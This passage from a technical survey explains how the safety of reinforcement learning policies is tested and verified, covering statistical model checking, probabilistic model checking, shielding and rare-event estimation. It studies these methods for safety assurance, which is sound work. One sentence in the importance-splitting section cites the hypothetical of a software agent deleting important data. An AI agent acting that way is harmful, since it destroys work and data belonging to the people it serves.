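The number of runs a cell needs depends mainly on how mixed the outcomes are. By the textbook formula, estimating the goal probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 9,600 runs if half of them reach the goal, but only about 1,500 if 96% do. This explains what Gros and colleagues call an easy-hard-easy pattern. A network is quick to test early in training, when it crashes almost every time, and again once it is well trained and nearly always succeeds. Testing takes longest in between, when the same start sometimes leads to the goal and sometimes to a crash.

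The pattern also appears within a single track. Gros and colleagues compared a good and a bad network on an enlarged version of Barto-big. Near the start line, where the bad network typically failed, testing it took less time than testing the good one. In the first curve its results were mixed, and testing it sometimes took ten times as long or more. A simple hand-written controller needed more test runs than the trained networks. Klauck explains that the controller drove close to the walls, where a single failed action could cause a crash, while the networks had learned to keep their distance.

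Gros and colleagues tested how the computation required grows with map size by dividing every cell of Barto-big into N × N smaller cells, for N up to 5, and training five networks at each size. Klauck reports that they lowered the chance of action failure to 10% to make the large maps easier. The largest model had almost 150 million states. Evaluating well-trained networks took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 runs per cell, a number that barely grew with map size. The time per cell grew roughly in proportion to map size because each run took more steps.

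A full map still takes much more computation as the cells get smaller, since dividing each cell into 5 × 5 gives 25 times as many starting points. The scaling study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. Testing the cells in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. An engineer who only wants to find large weak regions could test a fraction of the cells, at the risk of missing a small one.

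### Training on the weak regions

Once a map shows where a network is weak, an engineer can retrain it in those regions by hand. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) automates this. The agent first trains for 10,000 runs. Training then pauses after every further 10,000 runs while DSMC estimates how well the current network performs from each region of starting states. On Racetrack, training has ten such stages and 110,000 runs in total. The estimates during training allow an error of 0.05 because they are used only to find weak regions, not to certify that a region is safe.

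One version of the method, evaluation-based initial distribution (EID), uses the estimates to decide where the next training runs start. If E(J) is the performance from region J, scaled so that 0 is worst and 1 is best, and β(J) is the original probability of starting there, the new probability is

p(J) = (1 − E(J) + ε) β(J) / Σ_K (1 − E(K) + ε) β(K),

where the sum runs over all regions K. Suppose there are two equally likely regions, from which the car reaches the goal in 90% and 40% of runs. With ε = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, their weights are 0.3 and 0.8. About 73% of the next runs then start in the weaker region. The constant ε ensures that the network still practises in regions it has mastered, because it might otherwise forget how to drive there.

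Many algorithms store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. The other version, evaluation-based prioritised replay (EPR), makes the algorithm replay more often the moves from runs that began in weak regions, without changing the starting points. Both versions can use the probability of reaching the goal as E while still training on the ordinary reward. This is useful because a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else gives an untrained agent too little to learn from.

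On Racetrack, the two versions reduced the variance of the reward across starting cells by up to about 40% compared with the standard deep Q-learning algorithm. The largest reduction was on Maze, the track with the most complicated layout. The probability of reaching the goal rose on Maze and another track, River, but not on the simpler Barto-big track. It rose especially in dead ends where the car has to move away from the goal before it can approach it.

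The method works less well when the underlying algorithm learns badly. With A2C, the agent never learned to reach the goal from most of Maze, and concentrating training on weak regions helped only a little. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best result from several training runs, which makes every method look better than it would in a typical run.

### RARE: restarting from saved states

Evaluation stages need a wide choice of starting states, but many tasks always begin in the same place. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, addressed this with RARE, which creates new starting points from states that the agent has already visited. It alternates between learning and evaluation:

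1. The simulator restores a state from an archive, or uses an original starting state, and the agent trains from there.
2. The program adds a visited state to the archive if the network predicts its value badly or has rarely seen anything like it.
3. At the next evaluation, the program reduces the archive to a fixed number of varied states and runs DSMC from each of them.
4. It estimates how far the policy could still improve from each state and directs later training to the states with the most room for improvement.

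The quantity in the last step, called regret, is the difference between the best possible performance from a state and the current performance. The best possible performance is unknown during training, so RARE uses the best result it has recorded from nearby states, or 1 if it has recorded none.

Using regret instead of success rate changes which regions are favoured. Suppose the agent reaches the goal in 50% of runs from a dead end, where no earlier policy has done better, and in 70% of runs from an open stretch, where an earlier policy reached 95%. Evaluation stages would favour the dead end because its success rate is lower. RARE would favour the open stretch because an earlier policy did better there. However, if the agent has never found a good way out of the dead end, RARE may underestimate the regret there and treat an avoidable weakness as unavoidable.

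In one Racetrack example, the agent trained with RARE reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from the states it has seen least often. RARE also did better on two complicated tracks, but not on River. In a grid world with a door and moving obstacles, deep Q-learning never found the goal. RARE and Go-Explore both did, and RARE performed clearly better. Gros and colleagues also tested RARE without its regret estimate on a track with a difficult alley. This version spent too much of its training on the alley and performed worse overall, although they had designed the track to show that effect.

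The averages in these experiments leave out agents that never reached the goal, so a method that works very well in half of its training runs and fails in the rest could look better than one that always works fairly well. The result of 0.74 is also reported without the optimal value for that track, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures a better policy could avoid.

RARE's comparisons do not count the simulation runs used for evaluation either. On Maze, the archive holds 151 states, and by the textbook formula each may need up to about 385 runs for an error of 0.05. One evaluation could therefore take some 58,000 runs, compared with 10,000 training runs between evaluations. That many runs take little time on Racetrack but might take too long in a slow simulator.

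### Testing a policy that trained on its own test results

Results that guided training can't also serve as the final evidence of safety, because they describe an earlier version of the network. Choosing the weakest regions also makes later progress look larger than it is. Suppose 100 cells all have a true goal probability of 0.80 and each gets 250 test runs. The ten lowest estimates will average about 0.76 by chance. New runs from those ten cells would average about 0.80, an apparent improvement of four percentage points without any training.

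As with choosing the best of many policies, testing the finished network on fresh runs with new random numbers removes the bias, even if earlier tests influenced every stage of its training. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* and the RARE study both evaluate the final policy separately, with an error of 0.01 for goal probabilities. They assess improvement during training separately, by comparing the final policy with one that had the same number of ordinary training runs.

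A test that always uses the same few starting states can miss failures, even if it draws fresh random numbers for each run. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* divides the possible starts into regions and evaluates one representative of each. On Racetrack this covers every start, because each region contains only one state, a cell with the car at rest. In the grid world with moving obstacles, each region includes every direction the agent can face and every arrangement of six obstacles, so training could improve performance from the representative while other arrangements remained dangerous. The final evaluation draws the directions and obstacles at random, so it also covers arrangements that the training evaluations missed.

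### Too many starting states, and cars that are already moving

A heat map works best when a few meaningful regions cover the possible starting states. Gros and colleagues suggest dividing states by physical location for many tasks, but do not settle how to divide them in others. For a robot arm with seven joints, even ten positions per joint would give ten million starting states, and a complete map at 1,500 runs per state would take 15 billion runs. If the network receives camera images, the tester also needs a way to generate the right image for each state. RARE's archive reduces the number of states to test, but its published results also come from grids. In a Saarland University thesis, Scherer (2025) notes that RARE had been demonstrated only in discrete settings.

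Even on Racetrack, the maps cover only cars that start at rest. The braking car in the state "far" can't avoid all risk because it is already moving, but a stationary car in the same cell can stay where it is. A heat map could therefore mark the cell as safe even if cars that arrive at speed regularly crash there. The runs used to make the map pass through many moving states, but each crash is counted towards the cell where the run began, even if the car got into trouble elsewhere.

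Testing more starting velocities would fix this, but with 11 possible speeds along each axis, every cell would need 121 estimates instead of one. Klauck describes TraceVis, a visualisation tool for Racetrack that can show how the probability of hitting a given section of wall depends on starting position and velocity. RARE can also test cars in motion, because its archive stores states that the agent reached while driving during training. The archive may therefore lack a dangerous combination of position and velocity that the agent never encountered.

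## Calculating or bounding the probability from a model

A Racetrack heat map takes thousands of runs per cell. If the simulator's rules are available as a complete MDP, a program can calculate the crash probability from every state at once, including states in which the car is already moving, without simulating any runs. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking.

### One equation per state

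In the Markov chain of a fixed policy, let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe and 0 if no sequence of moves leads from s to an unsafe state. For any other state, it is an average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. For the car that brakes twice, the equations are:

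- x(crashed) = 1
- x(stopped) = 0
- x(near) = 0.8 × x(stopped) + 0.2 × x(crashed) = 0.2
- x(far) = 0.8 × x(stopped) + 0.2 × x(near) = 0.04

This is the same 0.04 as before, and it has no confidence interval because the calculation used no samples.

The braking car never returns to an earlier state, so its equations can be solved one after another, but most chains contain loops. Suppose a car going round a track crashes in 0.1% of laps, leaves the track safely in 0.9% and otherwise starts another lap. If x is the probability that it eventually crashes, x = 0.001 + 0.99x, which gives x = 0.1. This equation covers runs of any length, whereas a simulation has to stop after a finite number of steps. A car parked forever has the equation x = x, which every number satisfies, so the program first has to find all states that can't lead to a crash and set their crash probabilities to zero.

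A time limit changes the calculation only slightly. If x_k(s) is the probability of an unsafe event within k steps from state s, then x_0(s) is 0 for every safe state, and each later x_k comes from applying the same average to x_{k-1}. For the braking car in "far", x_1 is 0 and x_2 is 0.04.

Programs usually solve large sets of equations by repeated approximation, so an "exact" result is accurate only to a chosen precision. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Storm computes the players' best chance of winning as 0.631 at its default precision of one in a million, but as 0.582 when the precision is loosened to 0.1.

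### Leaving the policy open

The same method works before anyone has chosen a policy. Each state then gets the lowest value that any available action can achieve:

x(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s′).

In "near", braking gives 0.2 and the other two actions give 1, so the minimum is 0.2. In "far", braking again gives the minimum, 0.04. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the worst case, which is 1 in both states because a car that coasts twice always crashes.

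Every possible policy therefore has a crash probability between 0.04 and 1 from "far". The upper bound is too high to be useful here, but if it were within the safety limit, every policy would meet the limit and nobody would need to examine the network. The lower bound is the risk that no policy can avoid, and Gros and colleagues compared their Racetrack networks with the same kind of minimum.

The calculation also produces a policy that achieves the minimum. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) justifies training a network instead on the grounds that calculating the best policy becomes infeasible for larger MDPs because the number of states explodes. The orchard game has 90 states with two trees of two fruits each, and 22,469 in the full version with four trees of four fruits each. Checking one fixed policy takes less computation because the program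 can skip states the policy never reaches and has no choices to compare.

### Checking a trained network

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, apply this to policies that choose their actions partly at random. Their program works as follows:

1. It starts in the initial state and queries the network for the probability of each action.
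2. It adds every state that an action with a probability above zero can lead to.
3. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear.
4. It combines the randomness of the policy and the environment into one chain, P(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) T(s, a, s′), summed over actions, and passes the chain to Storm.

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the braking car's policy brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1. From "near" it crashes with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. From "far" it crashes with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.28 ≈ 0.078, almost double the 0.04 for a car that always brakes. An earlier method simplified such policies by always taking the most likely action, which here is braking, so it would give 0.04.

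Gross and Spieker compared the two methods on simplified versions of two Atari games, Freeway and Crazy Climber, and on a grid world called Avoidance with two moving obstacles. They also checked each environment with the policy left open. Each cell gives the probability, the number of states and the total time:

| Property | Most likely action only | Actual policy | Highest for any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
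| Freeway: a chicken crosses the road | 0.70; 123; 2.5 s | 0.70; 496; 11 s | 1.00; 496; 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: a falling object hits the climber | 0.00; 8,192; 146 s | 1.00; 40,960; 1,313 s | 1.00; 40,960; 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84; 625; 1.5 s | 0.84; 15,625; 1,325 s | 1.00; 15,625; 2.0 s |

In Crazy Climber, the climber is never hit if it always takes the most likely action, but is certain to be hit eventually under the policy as trained. The property has no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move at each step can make an eventual hit certain. Anyone who plans to deploy the policy with its randomness switched off needs the figure in the first column.

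Skipping unreached states reduced only the number of transitions, because the random policy could reach every state in the full model in all three environments. Building the chain, which requires a network query for each state, took nearly all of the time. Storm's calculation took a negligible share.

Because the program only queries the network, the network can have any number of layers and neurons. The method requires finite sets of states and actions, and a policy that decides from the current state alone. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to policies for maintaining a network of bridges, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models acting as policies. The sepsis study removes the policy's inputs one at a time and recalculates the patient's survival probability, which shows how much the policy depends on each measurement.

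A recent experiment by Gross shows why checking individual decisions can't replace the full probability calculation. Language models wrote the weights of small networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states, yet its probability of meeting the requirement was zero. Two other networks, which only had to complete the jobs, chose an optimal action in 39% of states and still succeeded with probability 1, because their mistakes did not affect the outcome from the starting state.

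### Continuous states and MOSAIC

A pole's angle can take infinitely many values, so no program can write an equation for each one. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) addresses this with an algorithm called MOSAIC, which groups states into regions and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability for each region.

MOSAIC needs the network's weights, the equations of motion and a description of possible faults. In the experiments, the fault was a "sticky" action, meaning that the controller had a 0.2 probability of carrying out an action twice instead of once. Each region is a box that gives a range for every variable, such as an angle between 2 and 3 degrees and a speed between 0 and 1 degree per second.

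The algorithm first determines which actions the network chooses inside each box. For a given action, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive where it does not. It then calculates lower and upper bounds on this output over the whole box. If both bounds are negative, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box. If both are positive, the network never chooses it there. If zero lies between them, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

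For each piece with a single action, MOSAIC calculates a new box that contains every state the system could be in one step later, with and without the fault. It repeats both operations for each new box until it reaches the time limit or the box overlaps the failure states. Even a slight overlap counts as a failure.

The boxes and their transitions form a finite MDP. Its "choices" do not belong to the controller. They represent the analyst's ignorance of where in a box the system is, and the calculation always assumes the worst piece. Bacci and Parker prove that the resulting maximum is at least as high as the true failure probability of every state in the starting box:

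Pr(failure within k steps from s) ≤ maximum probability for the box containing s.

The bound can be much too high. If one region contained both "far" and "near", its bound would be at least 0.20, although a car in "far" crashes with probability 0.04. Splitting the region would give each part its own bound. MOSAIC automatically splits starting regions whose bounds are too high, but then has more regions to process.

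Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum that the controller must hold upright and on a cart with a pole balanced on it. Both networks had three layers of 64 neurons.

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in a state | 2 | 4 |
| Time limit | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Regions in the model | up to about 160,000, or 225,000 after refinement | up to about 75,000 |
| Time taken | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

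The upper bound on the failure probability was exactly zero for part of the pendulum's starting range, so the controller cannot fail from there within seven steps, even if every action sticks. No number of simulated runs could prove that. After 50 rounds of splitting, this safe area grew. Large parts of the cart's starting range also had bounds close to zero.

Seven steps is very short, however, compared with training runs of up to 1,000 steps, and a controller can be safe for the first seven and still fall later. Each further step increases the number of regions, which slows the calculation, and tends to widen the boxes, which loosens the bounds.

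Later work has removed some of these restrictions. Gross and Spieker describe a 2021 method by Bacci and others that proves a system stays in a safe region indefinitely, using regions with more flexible shapes than boxes. In 2022, Bacci and Parker extended their approach to policies that choose actions probabilistically. Gross and Spieker object that these methods scale badly to networks with many layers and neurons because they have to analyse the weights.

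*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers systems of several agents, including networks with memory, and checks properties with or without a time limit. On properties with a time limit, the method was up to ten times as fast as earlier ones. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide every property that has no time limit, so some of those checks may end without an answer. The environment model lists what might happen next but assigns no probabilities. A proof of safety therefore covers every possible outcome, which is a stronger guarantee than a small violation probability, but the method can't certify a system like the braking car, for which some crashes are unavoidable.

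### Shielding: a check before every action

Shielding checks each action just before the agent takes it, rather than checking a finished policy, and replaces actions that are too risky. In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli train a task policy to earn reward and, alongside it, a backup policy only to avoid violations. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this probability is below the risk budget for that step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

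When the braking car is in "far" and the backup policy always brakes, braking has a risk of 0.04, coasting 0.2 and speeding up 0.84. With a budget of 0.1, the shield lets the car brake and blocks the other two actions. The shield's decision doesn't depend on how the task policy chose its action, so nobody has to verify that policy's network, however large it is.

Goodall and Belardinelli's main theorem gives an upper bound of ε on the shielded agent's violation probability. It requires the backup policy to have a violation probability below ε from every starting state, and the budgets for all steps to add up to no more than ε.

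The proof seems to leave out the risk incurred while the backup policy is in control. Suppose the limit ε is 5% and the third step has a budget of 2.5%. The car starts in "far", where the backup policy has a 4% risk, so both conditions can hold. The budgets for the first two steps are too small to allow any action, so the backup policy brakes. If the car stops safely, the task policy proposes a manoeuvre with a 2% chance of a crash, and the shield allows it. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 5.9%, which exceeds the limit. A safe version of the guarantee adds the backup policy's risk from the start to the sum of the budgets, giving 9% here and always less than 2ε. The correction is small if the backup policy is almost perfectly safe from the start.

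The budgets are also hard to set. Dividing ε equally among the steps blocks too many harmless actions, so the practical version keeps a running budget and subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation at each step. The budgets for successive steps can then add up to far more than ε, so the theorem no longer applies.

All of this assumes that the shield can calculate the risk correctly. Goodall and Belardinelli consider three cases: the transition probabilities are known, the program estimates them from experience, or it learns the risk of each action directly. In every case they assume that the harm from a dangerous action appears within a fixed number of steps, as when a car that brakes too late soon hits the obstacle.

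They tested the method in small simulated environments. In Media Streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty. In Bridge Crossing, it crosses a slippery grid without touching lava, and in Mini Pacman it collects food while avoiding a ghost. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation over the last 100 training runs, averaged over ten repeats:

| Environment | States | Permitted | No shield | Known model | Estimated model | Risk learned directly |
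|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 20 | 4 | 100 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Bridge Crossing | 400 | 5 | 63 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mini Pacman | 8,124 | 1 | 60 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 10.6 |

The shield worked well with a known model. The 4.9% in Media Streaming is within the statistical error of the permitted 4%, and the agent in Mini Pacman collected the food in nearly every run. Agents using ProbShield, an earlier shield that also needs a known model, earned less reward in all four environments where Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two shields.

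The results are weaker when the agent has to learn the risks, at least in Mini Pacman, the largest environment. There, the version that learned risk directly had over ten times the permitted violations. The version that used an estimated model came close to the limit, but it collected the food in only about 6% of runs.

The theory for estimated models also requires the agent to try each action in each state a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)² × |S|, where H is how far ahead the shield looks, ε′ is the permitted error and |S| is the number of states. With the experiment's settings for Media Streaming, which has only 20 states, this is about two billion tries of each action in each state, ignoring a further logarithmic factor. The training runs were far too short to meet this requirement, so the good results there are experimental evidence and are not guaranteed by the theorem.

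For video games, Goodall and Belardinelli replace the table of probabilities with a neural network trained to predict what happens next. Before each action, the program simulates 512 short futures and counts the violations. In the Atari game Seaquest, one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Under this rule, the method cut violations by about 86% compared with the same learning algorithm without a shield. Under a different rule, which the unshielded agent already had a strong incentive to follow, it cut violations by only about 16%. A guarantee would require knowing that the learned predictions are accurate.

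### Calculation and sampling compared

| | Calculation from a full model | Bounds from regions | Sampled runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | every transition probability | equations of motion and network weights | a simulator that can run the policy |
| What it proves | the probability, up to numerical error | an upper limit on the probability | an interval with a stated confidence |
| What makes it slow | many reachable states | long time limits, many variables, large networks | high precision, long runs |
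| Very small probabilities | little extra work | possible, if the bounds are tight enough | millions of runs or more |

Sampling scales clearly better than calculation. Gross and Spieker's largest chain had 40,960 states and took about 22 minutes to build. At the same speed, a chain with the 150 million states of the largest Racetrack model would take nearly eight weeks, if it fitted in memory. Sampling needs only a few thousand runs to estimate the probability from one starting cell of that model, although a single calculation gives the probability for every state in the chain.

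Several techniques help model checkers handle larger problems. Volk and colleagues shrink the orchard game by 95% by merging states that behave identically, and they store the game's nearly 45,000 transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes. Such savings depend on regularities in the model. Requirements that involve history make the model larger, because the checker has to track progress towards a violation as well as the state of the world. One rule in the RECREG experiments, which gives the agent ten steps to carry out a task, needs 22 stages of progress, so a grid of 225 states becomes a model of 4,950 states.

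For small models, calculation can be both faster and more precise than sampling. In Mini Pacman, training with RECREG ran at about 250 steps per second when it checked each action by calculation, and at about 27 when it used 10,000 sampled runs per check.

The difference between calculating and sampling is greatest for rare events. If each attempt to brake failed with probability 0.001, the car that brakes twice would crash on average once in a million runs. Calculating this takes the same two lines of arithmetic as before, whereas a tester using samples would need about three million crash-free runs to confirm a limit that low. The analyst still has to check the solver's settings, because an absolute error of one in a million would be as large as the answer.

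### What an exact result is exact about

Apart from numerical error and possible software bugs, these methods give certainty about the property being checked in the model, whereas testing gives only confidence. For Freeway, 0.70 is the true probability that the policy crosses the road in the model. But the model is a simplified version of the game, with fewer pixels and a chicken that stays in the middle column, and the calculation gives no information about the original game.

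The result also holds only for the property that was checked. Gross's pipeline produced six taxi networks that completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked the same networks on three jobs, four completed all three with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original check was correct, but it covered only behavior up to the end of the second job.

Model checking can show how much an error in a model's probabilities would matter, though not whether those probabilities match the real world. An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, and the model checker calculates the best and worst results that the ranges allow. If the brakes fail with a probability between 0.15 and 0.25, independently at each attempt, the crash probability for the car that brakes twice lies between 0.0225 and 0.0625. Volk and colleagues did the same for the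 orchard game, letting the probability of each face of the die vary from 5/36 to 7/36. The players' best chance of winning, 0.631 with a fair die, then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80.

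## Measuring failures too rare to meet by chance

Most simulators don't come with the complete model that a model checker needs, so testers have to sample runs even when failures are rare. Rare failures still matter if an agent is widely used. If people run an agent a billion times a day and one run in a million does serious damage, that is about 1,000 damaging runs a day.

With n plain runs and a violation probability p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error,

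√( (1 − p) / (np) ),

which for small p is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. At p = 0.01 this means about 10,000 runs, and at one in a million about 100 million. For one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, put the number at about 100 billion.

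Even at CRAX's highest speed, 100 million runs of 1,000 steps would take about 28 hours. The three million failure-free runs that put p below one in a million take less time, but they don't show whether p is just below the limit or a thousand times lower.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

Testers can find failures sooner by searching for them deliberately, for example by training simulated drivers to cause collisions. This helps engineers debug a policy, but it doesn't give a violation probability. A policy that crashes in 90% of runs with hostile drivers might crash in one run in ten or one in ten million with ordinary drivers, depending on how often ordinary drivers behave like the hostile ones.

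Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for plausible failures. They developed it to test ACAS X, which advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The search is a reinforcement learning problem. An adversary chooses the disturbances at every step and earns a reward for bringing the aircraft dangerously close. It also loses reward for each disturbance, by an amount equal to the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability. These penalties add up to the negative logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the adversary earns the highest total reward by finding the most probable failing run. Later versions replaced the original tree search with neural networks and tested simulated self-driving cars.

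The probability of the most likely failing run is only a lower bound on the violation probability and can be far below it. If 10,000 different runs lead to a failure and each has a probability of one in ten million, the violation probability is 0.001, which is 10,000 times the probability of any one of them. Search methods also tend to cover only part of the possible failures, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*.

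### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulated runs and then corrects for the change. Let P(r) be the original probability of run r, and let F(r) be 1 if the run contains the unsafe event and 0 if it doesn't. The violation probability is the sum of P(r)F(r) over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability Q(r) leaves the sum unchanged:

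p = Σ P(r) F(r) = Σ Q(r) × [P(r)/Q(r)] × F(r).

The tester can therefore draw n runs from Q, called the proposal, and count each failure as w(r) = P(r)/Q(r) instead of 1:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(rᵢ) F(rᵢ).

This estimate equals p on average if every failing run possible under P is also possible under Q. The same arithmetic can be used to reweight data from a real system and evaluate a new policy.

If the braking car has four free cells before the wall instead of one, it has five attempts to brake and crashes only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The tester raises the brakes' failure rate to 0.7 in the simulator, so 0.7⁵ ≈ 16.8% of runs end in a crash. Each crash gets the weight (0.2/0.7)⁵ = (2/7)⁵ ≈ 0.0019.

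| | Brakes fail at 0.2 | Brakes fail at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simulated runs that crash | 0.00032 | 0.168 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0019 |
| Average result | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |
| Variance of one run's result | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Runs for a 10% relative standard error | about 312,000 | about 495 |

The average is the same, but the estimate needs about 630 times fewer runs. A batch of 500 runs would contain about 84 crashes, and 84 × 0.0019 / 500 ≈ 0.00032.

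Raising the failure rate to 1 would work even better, because every run would then crash with a weight of exactly 0.00032, and one run would give the right answer. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove that, in general, the ideal proposal is Q*(r) = P(r)F(r)/p, which produces only failing runs, in their original proportions. The formula contains p, which the tester is trying to find, so practical methods can only approximate the ideal proposal. The braking car is an exception because only one sequence of events leads to a crash.

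Long runs make a good proposal harder to find. A run's weight is the product of one factor for each altered random event, so small differences compound. If the proposal changes a probability by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, the weight can change by a factor of about 21,000. A few runs with very large weights may then determine the whole estimate.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the car has a second fault that the tester doesn't know about. In one run in 2,000, the accelerator sticks at the start and the car crashes whether or not the brakes work. The true crash probability is 0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.00082. The tester still makes only brake failures more frequent, so the accelerator still sticks in only one run in 2,000.

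A batch of 500 runs has a 78% chance of containing no stuck accelerator. The estimate is then about 0.00032, with a 95% interval from about 0.00026 to 0.00038, but the true probability is more than twice the upper end. Most of the other batches contain one such crash, which has a weight of 1 and adds 0.002 to the estimate, making it nearly three times the true probability. The estimates are still correct on average, but most are too low and have intervals too narrow to include the true probability.

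A common check on the weights, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², would not expose this. It is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative as the actual ones. In a batch without a stuck accelerator, every crash has the same weight, so the effective number of crashes equals the actual number, which is the best possible result. Yang and colleagues likewise say of their own method that observed weights can't show whether the proposal covers unobserved failures.

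Renganathan and Booth warn that a proposal can also be worse than plain sampling. If the proposal made the accelerator stick in only one run in 20,000, each crash in those runs would have a weight of 10, and the variance would be about six times that of plain sampling.

The problem is easy for a tester who knows about the fault. If the tester makes the accelerator stick in 30% of the simulated runs and the brakes fail at 0.7 in the rest, about 150 runs are enough for a 10% relative standard error. Searching for failures first therefore helps the tester estimate their probability, because each new kind of failure can be added to the proposal.

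### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves every probability in the simulator unchanged. It divides the way to a failure into levels and restarts runs from the states that got furthest. For the car with five attempts to brake, the level can be the number of failed attempts so far:

1. Start 2,000 runs and stop each one after the first attempt. In about 400 of them, the brakes fail.
2. Save the states of those 400 runs and start 2,000 new runs from them with fresh random numbers. In about 400 of these, the second attempt fails.
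3. Do the same for the third, fourth and fifth attempts.
4. Multiply the five measured shares.

Each share is about 0.2, so the product is about 0.00032. The relative variance of each share is 0.8/(0.2 × 2,000) = 0.002, and the five add up to 0.01, which gives a relative standard error of 10%. Reaching that error takes 10,000 partial runs instead of 312,000 full ones. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. If a probability of one in a million is split into six levels with a share of 0.1 each, the same error takes about 32,000 partial runs instead of 100 million full ones. These figures assume all states saved at a level are equally dangerous, as they are here. If only a few of them can lead to a failure, the error is larger.

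The method needs a simulator that can reset exactly and chance events that continue after the restart. If the scenario fixes everything in advance, a restarted run repeats the same outcome. Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001, instead makes small random changes to the scenarios that came closest to failure. It also estimates the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities.

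Splitting also needs a score that rises as a failure approaches, such as the number of failed attempts or the closeness of an obstacle. A bad score causes the same problem as a bad proposal. For example, the number of failed attempts does not help predict a stuck accelerator. Some failures have no natural score. Yang and colleagues give the example of a software agent deleting important data, which it either does or does not do. The ideal score would be the probability that a run will end in failure, given everything that has happened so far. At the start of the run, that score is the violation probability, so calculating it would solve the original problem.

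### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Without such a score, and with almost no failures to learn from, it is hard to know which situations the proposal should favour. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind solved this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by using runs from earlier in the agent's training, when agents fail much more often. They trained a neural network on those runs to predict f(x), the probability that a run from starting condition x will fail.

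To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, they used importance sampling, choosing each starting condition x with a probability proportional to P(x)√f(x), where P(x) is its original probability and f(x) is its predicted risk. The square root is the best choice because chance still affects what happens after the start. If one starting condition has 100 times the predicted risk of another, its probability is therefore scaled up by only ten times as much.

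One test used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and varied the shape of the track. The other used a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over, and varied its initial pose.

| Runs needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
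| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor made the search for a failure about 198 times faster for the car and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid (medians over five agents). It made estimating the failure rate only 14 and 34 times faster, where an estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. A search can stop at the first failure it finds, whereas an estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure.

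For comparison, Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates separately, using five million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. That many runs made the measurements accurate to within about 5% for the car and 20% for the humanoid. The comparison is strong evidence that the estimates were right for these agents.

The experiments also show that plain tests can mislead. The humanoid had fewer than 300,000 training runs, and a test with 300,000 more would still have a 6.5% chance of finding no failure. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent by plain sampling, 36 had not failed by the end of the evaluation, so they could not rank those 36. With the predictor, they could choose a version over three times as reliable.

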